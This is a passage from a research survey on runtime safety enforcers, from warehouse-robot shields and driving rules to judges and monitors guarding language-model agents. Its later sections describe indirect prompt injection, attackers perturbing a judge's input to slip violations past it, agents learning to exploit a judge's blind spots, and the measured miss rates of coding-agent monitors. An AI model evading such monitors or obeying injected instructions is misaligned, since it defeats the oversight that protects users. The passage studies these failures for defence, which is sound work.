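Ray's method collects *n* known violations and has the judge score them. It multiplies *n* + 1 by the target miss rate τ, rounds down to a whole number *k*, and uses the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. This guarantees an average miss rate of at most τ if new violations resemble the known ones. A deliberate attacker can break that condition by altering the text the judge reads.

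If *k* is zero, no threshold is low enough to give the guarantee, so the enforcer blocks everything. With 17 example violations and a 5% target, *k* is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, rounded down to zero. A designer needs at least 19 example violations for a 5% target and at least 999 for the 0.1% target of the 50-call task.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while encountering hidden instructions meant to redirect them. The items were 97 ordinary requests and 35 malicious goals, and each calibration used half of them. With a 5% target, calibration made all 23 judges block everything. Each calibration included only 17 or 18 malicious goals, so even an excellent judge would have blocked everything.

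The results for looser targets are more informative about the judges. With a 10% target, a judge based on the model Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless items. Its threshold was stricter than the target required, again because there were so few examples. The judges also received only the text of each request, not the surrounding conversation, and some malicious goals look innocent on their own.

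With the same 10% target on a separate set of 60 hand-picked tool calls, a judge with 0.5 billion parameters blocked every harmless call, one with 3 billion blocked 58% and one with 7 billion blocked 3%. A false-intervention rate therefore depends on the judge, the target and the test cases. Model size alone is not a reliable guide, since it did not determine how well the 23 judges ranked the AgentDojo items.

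### What the blocking cost a running agent

Ray also ran a small agent on AgentDojo, with 949 episodes per condition. The strict enforcer used the 3-billion-parameter judge and blocked any call with a risk score of at least 50 out of 100. The lighter enforcer used the 7-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 70.

| Enforcer | Calls stopped | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
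| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict enforcer prevented most attacks but also made the agent fail more than a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The lighter one caused few such failures, but its overall effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

The strict enforcer was most clearly wasteful in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without an enforcer. It blocked 85% of calls there, and the completion rate fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. In banking it blocked 91% of calls, but the completion rate hardly changed, from 38.2% to 37.5%. The share of calls blocked is therefore a poor predictor of how many tasks an enforcer causes to fail.

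More interventions don't always provide more protection. An enforcer based on Gemma 2 9B stopped 35% of banking calls at its strictest setting. Task completion fell from 41% to 33%, while successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, a difference that could be due to chance.

The agent in these tests had 7 billion parameters and failed three-quarters of its tasks even without an enforcer. A stronger agent might fail fewer tasks because of false interventions, since it could find more ways around them, or it might fail more, since it would otherwise complete more tasks.

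### Why logs can't settle the cost

Counting the calls an enforcer would have blocked in an unprotected agent's log would take much less work, but it wouldn't show how the agent responds to a refusal. The agent may choose a safe alternative, repeat the call, give up or try something else unsafe.

Ray proves this with two systems that produce identical logs and identical judge scores when nothing blocks them. When an enforcer blocks the first call, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Preventing every violation therefore requires more intervention in one system than in the other, and no one can tell from the logs which system needs more.

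In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict enforcer and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter enforcer, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with an enforcer to changes in the agent's path after a block. Random variation may explain some of them, since the number of successful attacks on the unprotected agent fell from 45 to 38 between the two sets of runs.

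An enforcer can use this feedback to block fewer harmless proposals. In a small model by Ray, an agent whose first proposal is blocked makes a second one. The judge gives every second proposal the same score, but the second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first scored high and 2% if the first scored low. With a risk limit of 5%, the best enforcer that takes the first score into account blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode, compared with 1.14 for the best enforcer with a fixed threshold.

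An agent also triggers fewer further interventions when the enforcer explains exactly why it refused an action, even if the enforcer's rule stays the same. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied agents that manage computing infrastructure, where a record may change after an agent reads it but before it acts. In the cases they studied, the change had made the action unsafe, so the agent should not have retried. When the refusal said only that the record had changed, four small models retried after 48.2% of blocks. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried after 1.6%.

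Sah (2026) tested two open models on simulated airline and retail service in *The Verifier Tax*. The enforcer intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, they recovered at most 21% of the time, and almost never in complex retail tasks. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, that this finding rests on one study and needs replication. The low completion rate doesn't measure false interventions, because an agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions will fail even if the enforcer never blocks a harmless one.

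Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, found much better recovery in a simulation of medical evacuation planning. A scripted planner that didn't know the rules broke them in 77% of 400 episodes without an enforcer and in none with one. The enforcer reduced deliveries of casualty records from 100% to 85%. The planner recovered after about four in five refusals. In every episode it abandoned, no permitted destination was reachable, so the lost deliveries resulted from the rules themselves rather than from over-blocking.

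The same team also tested a small language model as the planner. The enforcer refused more calls in harmless episodes (4.6 per episode) than in episodes with a malicious instruction (2.4 per episode). There were only 12 episodes of each kind, and some refusals in harmless episodes may have been justified, because the planner without an enforcer once reached a forbidden state even when it had no malicious instruction.

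### Exact checks on the wrong facts

A rule that a program can check exactly may still block harmless actions if it is based on the wrong facts. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded AgentDojo runs. Each rule required approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data out. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

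The false alarms occurred mainly because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the rules fired on every risky type of action, whether or not a real user would have approved it. They fired on 79.2% of harmless runs in banking, where ordinary tasks involve payments, compared with 11.1% in travel. These percentages are shares of whole runs, so they are not comparable with a rate per call. They also come from logs, so they measure how often the rules would have intervened but not how many tasks would have failed.

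Zheng and colleagues show that the number of harmless actions an enforcer blocks can depend greatly on which conditions it checks. Suppose an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to publish it, but another program first adds an audit note to the record. An enforcer that blocks whenever the record's version number has changed will stop the agent, although the snapshot is still valid. Across 1,600 harmless changes, this check blocked 80% of the actions, and a stricter one that reacted to any change in the system blocked all of them. A check of the conditions that made the action safe, such as whether validation had passed, blocked none.

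None of these three checks let through a violation of the conditions the designers had listed. But the most permissive check missed all five hazards that were not on the list, such as an expired approval. The version check caught three of them because they happened to change the record. Checking only the listed conditions removes false interventions, but it relies on the list being complete.

An enforcer that ignores earlier events can block more harmless actions and miss more attacks. In their evacuation tests, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues compared their enforcer, which tracked approvals, locations and the content of messages, with one that examined each call alone. The simpler enforcer refused 3 of 9 harmless sequences because it couldn't take account of an earlier approval, and it missed 6 of 9 attacks because each step looked acceptable by itself. Their own enforcer made neither error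 under its strictest setting. The team designed both the rules and the test cases, which favours their enforcer.

Its first version still had a mistake that those 18 sequences did not reveal. It stored approvals under one name and sometimes looked them up under another. In randomly generated tests, it refused all 33 harmless requests to open a particular kind of data channel.

### When exact checks raise task success

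An enforcer can also help an agent finish its task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids, so an agent could cancel a non-refundable ticket and report success. Of the failures they observed, 78% left the database in a wrong state without an error message.

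Four added programs checked the booking records before each change. When a check blocks a harmful change, it gives the agent a reason, so the agent can still handle the request correctly. With GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a larger repeat gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this test was not repeated.

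The checks varied widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as wrong if the benchmark's own solution makes the blocked call. By that measure, the cancellation check was right in all 161 of its blocks, while the baggage check was wrong in 40 of 42, even though both were exact programs. An average over all the checks would have hidden the baggage check's high error rate.

The gain also depended on the tools. In a simulated shop whose tools already refuse forbidden changes, similar checks were redundant, and the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A bug that blocked corrected requests explains most of that drop.

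### Rates for deployed coding agents

Anthropic's figures come from Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Its enforcer, called auto mode, allows read-only tools and edits inside the project without checks. A language model checks all other actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If an action is flagged, the model reasons about it at more length in the second stage and makes the final decision.

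| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, so it is fairly precise. The second comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

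If errors were independent, the first stage alone would wrongly block at least one action in 99% of harmless sessions with 50 such actions, and both stages together would do so in 18%. Anthropic accepts the remaining wrongful blocks because the agent usually needs only one retry after each. The agent receives the reason for the block and normally finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides instead.

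Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human reviewers. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses it, auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions, but this figure includes justified refusals. The announcement gives no new false-intervention rate, although Anthropic had changed the judge since the first measurements.

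OpenAI has published similar figures for Auto-review, the enforcer in its coding agent Codex. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond it. On internal traffic from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests. The approval rate was 99.93% when actions that stayed inside the sandbox were included. OpenAI says that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that exceeded what the user wanted, according to *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), an article about configuring Codex.

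The reviewer refused 0.9% of the actions it reviewed, or 0.07% of all actions, including those that needed no review. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, but users may approve dangerous requests out of habit, as Anthropic's testers did. Some of the refusals may therefore have been correct, so neither figure is exactly a false-intervention rate.

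## When is it right to assume an adversarial environment?

A worst-case shield is designed as if the forklift driver at the junction wanted a collision. Hardly any driver does, so a designer who chooses such a shield needs another justification. The simplest is that collisions do great harm, and for the junction we can calculate how much harm would justify the shield.

### The break-even cost of a collision

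Let a collision cost *C*, in the same units as the reward. The robot then earns 10 − 0.01*C* on average if it crosses at once, 9 − 0.001*C* if it waits and then crosses, and 6 if it takes the detour. The best choice depends on *C*:

| Best choice | Risks of 1% and 0.1% | Risks ten times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Cross now | *C* below 111 | *C* below 11 |
| Wait, then cross | *C* from 111 to 3,000 | *C* from 11 to 300 |
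| Detour | *C* above 3,000 | *C* above 300 |

The upper limit of 3,000 is the 3 points of reward the detour gives up divided by the 0.1% risk it avoids. If a point is worth a dollar, the worst-case shield is right to take the detour whenever a collision would cost more than $3,000, which includes almost any collision that injures someone but not one that only dents a crate. Above that limit, weighing expected costs leads to the same action as assuming a hostile driver.

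The last column is for a designer who has little data and fears the true risks are 10% and 1%. Planning for those figures lowers the upper limit to 300, so doubt about the probabilities favours the detour even if nobody is hostile. If the designer instead knew the risk after waiting was one in a billion, the limit would be 3 billion, more than the harm from almost any collision, but the shield would still force the detour.

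### Reasons to assume the worst

Some environments do contain an opponent. If a hostile driver could hit the robot whenever it entered the junction, the detour would be best for any *C* above 4. Even if only one driver in a thousand were hostile, the risk after waiting would roughly double to 0.2%, and the limit would fall to about 1,500. But past collision rates are a poor guide to the risk from such a driver, who can choose when to strike. The model should still give the opponent only the abilities a real one would have, so a hostile driver's forklift should be no faster than any other.

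A second reason is that the probabilities may be unknown. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. It would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

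An unknown environment is a good reason to distrust a single estimate, but it isn't necessarily hostile. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example that can be adapted to a warehouse robot. The robot can take either of two aisles. The same aisle is blocked on every trip, but the robot doesn't know which one. Over ten trips, it succeeds 5 times on average if it picks an aisle at random each time, and 9.5 times if it uses what it learned on the first trip. Against an opponent who could move the obstacle before every trip, it couldn't count on an average of more than 5.

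A third reason to assume an adversarial environment is that some harm is irreversible. Oh and colleagues argue that catastrophic failures should have a probability of exactly zero, because a limit on the expected number of violations still permits a rare disaster on a single run. Their filter plans for the worst case by guarding against every disturbance within known bounds, while the agent maximises its average reward within the filter's limits.

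Expected-cost reasoning can also account for irreversibility, at least in part. If a collision would destroy the robot but do no other harm, a robot with 1,000 trips left would lose at least 6,000 points of future reward, so it should take the detour. It should keep doing so until about 400 trips remain, when its future reward falls below 3,000 points. If the loss were unlimited, the detour would be justified however small the risk of crossing, but only if the detour itself carried no risk.

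Finally, a learning agent can exploit errors in the enforcer's model without hostile intent. Suppose a shield relies on 100 recorded crossings at each of 100 junctions, and every crossing carries a 1% risk of harm. By chance, about 37 of the junctions will have no recorded harm and will look safe to the shield. An agent rewarded for speed will learn to cross at those junctions because the shield allows it.

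To prevent this, the designer can use ranges that hold for all 100 junctions at once. After 100 safe crossings, the upper end of such a range is about 8%, compared with 3.6% for a range that only has to hold for one junction. The designer then assumes the worst about their own estimates without having to assume it about forklift drivers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar problem with simulators. A simulator may predict accidents accurately for one driving policy but not for the next, because the new policy may confuse human drivers by acting oddly in a way the simulator doesn't model.

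### Where worst-case assumptions go wrong

A full worst-case assumption rules out driving on a shared road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a multi-lane highway, surrounded by other cars, that can do nothing to ensure that none of them will hit it. They compare banning such situations to "staying in the parking lot". A worst-case model may also include impossible moves by other road users, like that of the forklift that appears from 20 metres away.

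Assuming the worst about other agents can restrict a robot very little if the assumption matters only near danger. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) describes a filter that runs separately on each of several robots, without information about what the others will do next. Each filter therefore assumes that every other robot will take the most dangerous action. If all the robots can satisfy their own safety conditions, the whole group is safe. According to the paper, the assumption should noticeably restrict the robots only near unsafe states. But a robot may have no command that satisfies its condition, even when the group could have stayed safe by coordinating.

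The fallback may also be dangerous. Stopping is safe for most warehouse robots, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an airliner can't stop in flight. If the detour had a 0.2% risk of an equally severe collision, waiting and crossing would be better for every value of *C*, because it would be both safer and more rewarding. A worst-case shield whose model left out that risk would force the robot to take the more dangerous route.

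People may also switch off an enforcer that interrupts them too often. Suppose the robot crosses immediately whenever its shield is off. A strict shield that staff disable on more than 10% of trips then leads to more collisions than a shield that always stays on and lets the robot wait and then cross.

### Limiting what the opponent can do

Most engineers who assume the worst do so only within limits. The robust barrier functions described earlier guard against every drift up to a stated strength. More generally, a designer can declare an operational design domain, which *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) defines as the set of assumptions under which a filter's check is valid. These include assumptions about the equations of motion, the range of disturbances and the perception system. A warehouse robot's domain might specify a dry floor and forklifts that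 never exceed 2 metres per second.

If forklifts sometimes break that speed limit, the guarantee holds only with some probability, as it did when the drift stayed within its bound on 99% of runs. The designer should therefore estimate how often the assumptions fail.

Sometimes there is no sensible limit to set on disturbances. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey, says worst-case design has been very successful in aerospace, but that assuming bounded, adversarial disturbances doesn't suit every application. Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods where nobody can bound the errors and disturbances. Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, instead looks for definitions of safety that degrade gracefully when a disturbance has no known upper limit. Such a filter might let a robot drift slightly past a boundary in an extreme gust, instead of providing no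 guarantee once the gust exceeds the design limit.

### Planning for a set of probabilities

A designer who knows something about the probabilities, but not their exact values, can use a robust MDP. It replaces the single set of transition probabilities *P* with a collection 𝒫 of plausible ones, called the uncertainty set. If *R*(π, *P*) is the average discounted reward of policy π under *P*, the designer looks for the policy that does best in its own worst case:

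- choose π to maximise the minimum, over all *P* in 𝒫, of *R*(π, *P*)

The ranges that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculated from samples define one such set. If 𝒫 has only one member, the result is an ordinary MDP. If 𝒫 contains every distribution over next states that the model allows, the designer is assuming the same opponent as a worst-case shield does. A worst-case shield therefore suits a designer who knows what can happen but nothing about how likely it is, and few designers are in that position.

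Grand-Clément shows that for a general uncertainty set, finding the worst case can be NP-hard even for one fixed policy. The usual remedy is to let the opponent choose the probabilities separately for each state or each state-action pair. This property, called rectangularity, allows algorithms much like those for ordinary MDPs.

Rectangularity can bring back impossible moves, though. A warehouse might have one forklift, which works all day near either the north or the south junction and creates a 1% risk there. A robot that crosses both junctions then faces a total risk of 1%. A rectangular set lets the opponent put the forklift at both junctions, so the calculated risk is about 2%. With one forklift and 20 junctions to cross, the calculated risk would be about 18%.

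*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) applies a similar idea to continuous systems. Its filter is a version of gatekeeper, the filter that intervened least in Kim and colleagues' simulations. This version limits the probability of failure under every distribution of disturbances close enough to the data.

Risk-averse planning is another compromise, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes but keeps the estimated probabilities. One common method is to judge each option by the average of its worst outcomes, say the worst 10%. If the robot waits and crosses, collisions make up 0.1% of all outcomes and therefore 1% of the worst tenth. The average over that tenth is 9 − 0.01*C*, so the detour is best when *C* is above 300. That is also the limit for a designer who fears that the risks are ten times as high as estimated. Grand-Clément discusses this connection between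 risk-averse and robust MDPs. Because of it, a designer can judge either how wrong the probabilities might be or how much the worst outcomes should count, whichever is easier.

### Assuming that others behave reasonably

On public roads, law and custom can limit other people's behaviour. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the safety rule to legal or passive safety, under which the agent isn't at fault for unavoidable harm caused by others. A stopped robot would satisfy such a rule even if a forklift drove into it.

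Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, turned this idea into Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They interpreted the legal duty of care as five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can without causing another. Each rule assumes a reasonable worst case instead of an absolute one.

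For the first rule, the worst case is that the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The minimum safe distance is:

- *d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*ₓ² / (2*B*), or zero if this is negative

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ₓ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, *a* is the most it may accelerate during that time, *b* is the least it will brake afterwards, and *B* is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. If the distance becomes too short, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder after the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car following this rule will never hit the front car, as long as the front car brakes no harder than *B* and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof for driving along a lane.

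The assumed value of *B* largely determines how conservative the rule is. For two cars at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8, the safe distance is 44 metres. In the absolute worst case, where the front car could stop instantly, it rises to 69 metres. A lane of cars keeping that distance would carry about a third fewer cars per hour than at 44 metres.

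One objection is that the front car may brake harder than the rule assumes. At 10 metres per second squared, it would stop in 5 metres less than at 8, and a car following at the minimum distance could hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and want regulators to set the values, including different ones for wet or icy roads. A regulator could base *B* on how hard real cars brake, but choosing the limit would then involve probabilities again.

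*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. A car tuned for one city's habits might block traffic in another or cut people off. The paper translates the RSS rules into a formal logic of obligations and permissions, partly to expose ambiguities.

Building safety around blame may also seem wrong, since a crash is just as harmful when someone else causes it. The fifth rule partly addresses this by requiring the car to prevent accidents that would be another driver's fault, but only if it still can. RSS doesn't require extra distance in case others behave unreasonably. A designer who wanted that protection could add a probabilistic limit to RSS.

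### Accidents and attacks on language-model agents

A language-model agent might delete the wrong file because it misread a request, or because an attacker hid an instruction in a web page that the agent read. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. An enforcer may be unable to distinguish the two deletions, but they call for different assumptions about the environment.

An enforcer's average error rate helps predict how many accidents it will miss, because nobody selects accidents to get past it. A judge that misses 1 in 1,000 harmful calls will catch nearly all the accidental ones. But an attacker who finds out which calls the judge misses can use those every time. An agent trained against the same judge could cause a similar problem without an attacker, like the robot that learned to cross at the 37 junctions.

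Ray calculates how much an attacker can weaken a calibrated judge. The attacker knows how the judge scores calls and where the threshold is, and can change what the judge reads by a limited amount, but can't change the action itself. Then:

- chance of a violation during an episode ≤ δ + *H*η, up to a maximum of 1

Here δ is the risk limit that the calibration guarantees without an attacker, *H* is the number of steps, and η is the most by which the attacker can raise the chance of a miss at any one step. With a limit of 5% and 50 steps, the bound rises quickly:

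| Attacker's effect per step (η) | Bound on the episode's risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.05% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% or more | 100%, so no guarantee |

A designer who can prove that η is small can restore the original limit by calibrating more strictly. Without an attacker, each of the 50 steps is allowed a miss rate of up to 0.1%. If η is 0.05%, the target drops to 0.05%. Meeting that target takes at least 1,999 example violations instead of 999 and usually blocks more harmless calls. If η is 0.1% or more, no target is strict enough to restore the limit.

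Current judges seem far from meeting that condition. In Ray's tests, small changes to a judge's input raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The tests used one fixed threshold, so they don't measure η at other thresholds. But if η were 20%, the bound would give no guarantee for tasks of five or more steps.

Ray also proves that assuming the worst about a judge can make it useless. If an attacker can make a violation score the same as any harmless call, an enforcer that relies on the score must block everything to be sure of catching every violation. A stricter threshold is therefore a poor defence against a capable attacker.

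### Keeping hostile text away from decisions

The alternative is to design the agent so that hostile text can't determine its actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a well-known design of this kind that splits the agent in two. One language model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program that sets which tools the agent may call and in what order. Another model, which has no tools, processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can check security rules before every call.

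Hostile text can distort a summary or affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a call that the program doesn't contain. CaMeL therefore treats all outside text as hostile without checking whether a particular call looks suspicious.

The drawback is that the agent has to plan before it has seen the data. If a meeting room is taken, an ordinary agent can look for another, but an agent using CaMeL can do so only if its program already includes that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the extra failures came from committing to a plan too early. In some other cases, one agent returned data for the wrong machine or dates, and the program continued anyway.

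One study tested the CaMeL defense with five language models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model, it reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because text that one agent had treated as data reached another agent as an instruction. A version that also keeps data and instructions apart between agents stopped all the attacks, but lowered success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

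The junction calculation can be used to estimate roughly when assuming an adversarial environment is worthwhile. On average, CaMeL completes about 22 fewer tasks in every 100 and prevents about 13 successful attacks in every 100 attempts. If one task in a thousand contains an attack, CaMeL is worthwhile only if a successful attack does about 1,700 times as much harm as a completed task does good. That is plausible for an agent that can empty a bank account, but not for one that sorts newsletters.

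The break-even figure depends on the attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test even without CaMeL, which suggests that a designer using a strong model gains less from it. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading this as immunity, because attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. Attackers are also likely to concentrate on valuable, poorly defended agents, so the share of tasks under attack won't stay fixed.

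Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison exaggerates the cost of such designs. Earlier studies found that they reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But those studies compared protected agents working alone with unprotected ones that, in practice, would have to ask a person before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues instead counted the tasks that each agent completed without needing any approval, using the model o3-mini:

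| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Unprotected, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted text from the planning model. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the model read the hidden text, but many later actions then need approval. Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues' design, also gives the agent knowledge of the rules so it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of ten separate actions.

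By this measure, assuming that outside text is hostile makes an agent more useful, because it removes the need to treat every action as suspect. Fewer approval requests should also make people less likely to approve them out of habit. The count assumes that people would approve every action needed for a harmless task and stop every attack, but real users would do worse at both.

Agents that remember earlier requests need the same protection over a longer period, since hostile text saved on Monday could influence a payment on Friday. *SPA* (2026) keeps the security labels attached to stored data from one request to the next.

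None of these designs prevents accidents. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that tracking the source of data can't catch a planning model that invents a fact or misunderstands the user. If someone asks an agent to delete old drafts and its plan deletes the wrong folder, the action passes because every instruction came from a trusted source. A calibrated judge is better suited to ordinary mistakes like this because they will probably resemble the examples used to calibrate it.

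## Can an enforcer loosen as the agent learns and stay safe?

A designer who knows little about a system has to start with wide safety margins. As the agent learns, it collects data that could justify narrower ones. But the data describe the system under the agent's current policy, and learning changes the policy.

Suppose a warehouse robot spends its first week driving at 1 metre per second, and its model predicts its position to within 5 centimetres on 95% of steps. The designer shrinks the safety margin to 5 centimetres. The robot then learns to drive at 2 metres per second, its wheels slip on turns, and the prediction errors reach 20 centimetres. The first week's measurements were correct but included no fast turns. The narrower margin may even have encouraged the faster driving by opening routes the robot previously had to avoid.

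### How badly an old margin can fit a new policy

Kushwaha and Biron (2026) measured this effect on simulated drones and walking robots in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*. Their enforcer combines a barrier function with a learned model, which adds calculated features to the state so that a linear equation can roughly predict the next step. To allow for prediction errors, the enforcer tightens its barrier condition by a margin. They set this margin to cover 95% of the errors made under the policy that collected the data.

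A fixed margin covered between 0.3% and 95% of the errors, depending on the trained policy. Coverage tended to be lower for policies whose actions differed more from those of the policy that collected the data.

The collecting policy added very little random noise to its actions, so only about 3% of the variation in its commands was independent of the state. The fitted model therefore couldn't separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state that prompted it. For one drone, it overestimated one motor's effect by 352% and got the direction of another motor's effect wrong. It still predicted the collecting policy's flights well, so testing it on those flights wouldn't have exposed the problem.

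Kushwaha and Biron then collected data with much more random variation in the actions, and also improved how they split the data and handled angles. The table shows the median share of errors that the margin covered on trained policies, against a target of 95%:

| Task | Little variation | More variation |
|---|---|---|
| Drone hovering in two dimensions | 72% | 96% |
| Drone following a path in three dimensions | 31% | 93% |
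| Walking robot | 23% | 64% |
| Running robot | 18% | 53% |

Widening the margin was a poor substitute for better data. Recalculating it from a distant policy's own flights restored coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times as large. In one case, the margin required a bigger correction than the motors could deliver in a single step. However, the extra variation in the better data also made flights more likely to go out of control, so that data would be more dangerous to collect on a real drone.

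These results replace ones the same researchers published earlier. They audited their study, corrected the benchmark and the learning algorithm, repeated every experiment and listed the claims that no longer held. One was that their filter eliminated violations in a pole-balancing task; the corrected evaluation found violations on about 14% of steps with the original learner. Another was a 96.8% reduction in violations for a drone. The benchmark had started some flights outside the permitted angles, and the path itself broke the speed limit on 41% of its steps. They also withdrew the claim that the size of the margin predicts how well the filter works. Other studies may have similar problems if they checked a margin only on the policy that supplied the data.

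### Testing the finished policy

Kushwaha and Biron now recommend choosing the margin after training. The designer freezes the policy, lists candidate margins from largest to smallest, and runs 300 new episodes with each. A margin passes if at most 8 episodes are unsafe. Testing stops at the first failure, and the designer uses the last margin that passed. The chance of choosing a controller whose true risk of an unsafe episode exceeds 5% is at most 5%, however inaccurate the model is.

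Of 80 trained policies, 68 passed, and none of these exceeded the 5% limit in 200 further episodes. The drones trained with one algorithm passed with no margin, because at most 3% of their steps came close enough to a boundary for the margin to matter. Certification reduced the walking robots' performance much more. With the same algorithm, their average return fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because the certified robots moved slowly.

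This method can safely loosen an enforcer only after learning has finished. Any further training or change in the environment invalidates the certificate. The 5% limit is also high for most real machines, and a lower limit would require many more episodes.

### Learning the size of disturbances

A margin can instead vary with the state, so that it stays wide wherever the agent has little experience. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, combined this idea with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which plans for the worst disturbance within a bound. Their robot records the difference between its actual motion and the model's prediction, and fits a Gaussian process to these differences. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from scattered measurements and gives a standard deviation for each estimate,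 which is small near the measurements and large far from them. The bound at each state is a confidence interval:

- disturbance at *x* = estimate at *x* ± *k* × standard deviation at *x*

The designer chooses *k* according to how much confidence the application needs. In the earlier example of a drifting floor, a robot with α = 0.5 stopped 1 metre from the wall because the drift might reach 0.5 metres per second. If measurements near the wall give a drift of 0.1 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.05, *k* = 2 gives an upper bound of 0.2, and the robot can get within 40 centimetres of the wall. It would keep the original bound in any part of the warehouse it has never visited.

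A policy that moves into unfamiliar states therefore has a wide margin there. But Fisac and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the disturbance depends on the state and not on the command, though they say the theory can easily be extended to include the command. The extension matters because much of the error in the Koopman study came from misjudging the effects of commands. A bound based only on the state could be too narrow for a policy that visits familiar states but issues different commands in them.

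In the experiment, a small drone learned to follow a vertical path near the ground without crashing, although the safety model treated it as a single point. The method is safe with high probability both during and after learning, provided that the Gaussian process's assumptions about how the disturbance varies are correct. Like other methods based on reachability, it suits systems with few variables.

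### Learning an unknown environment

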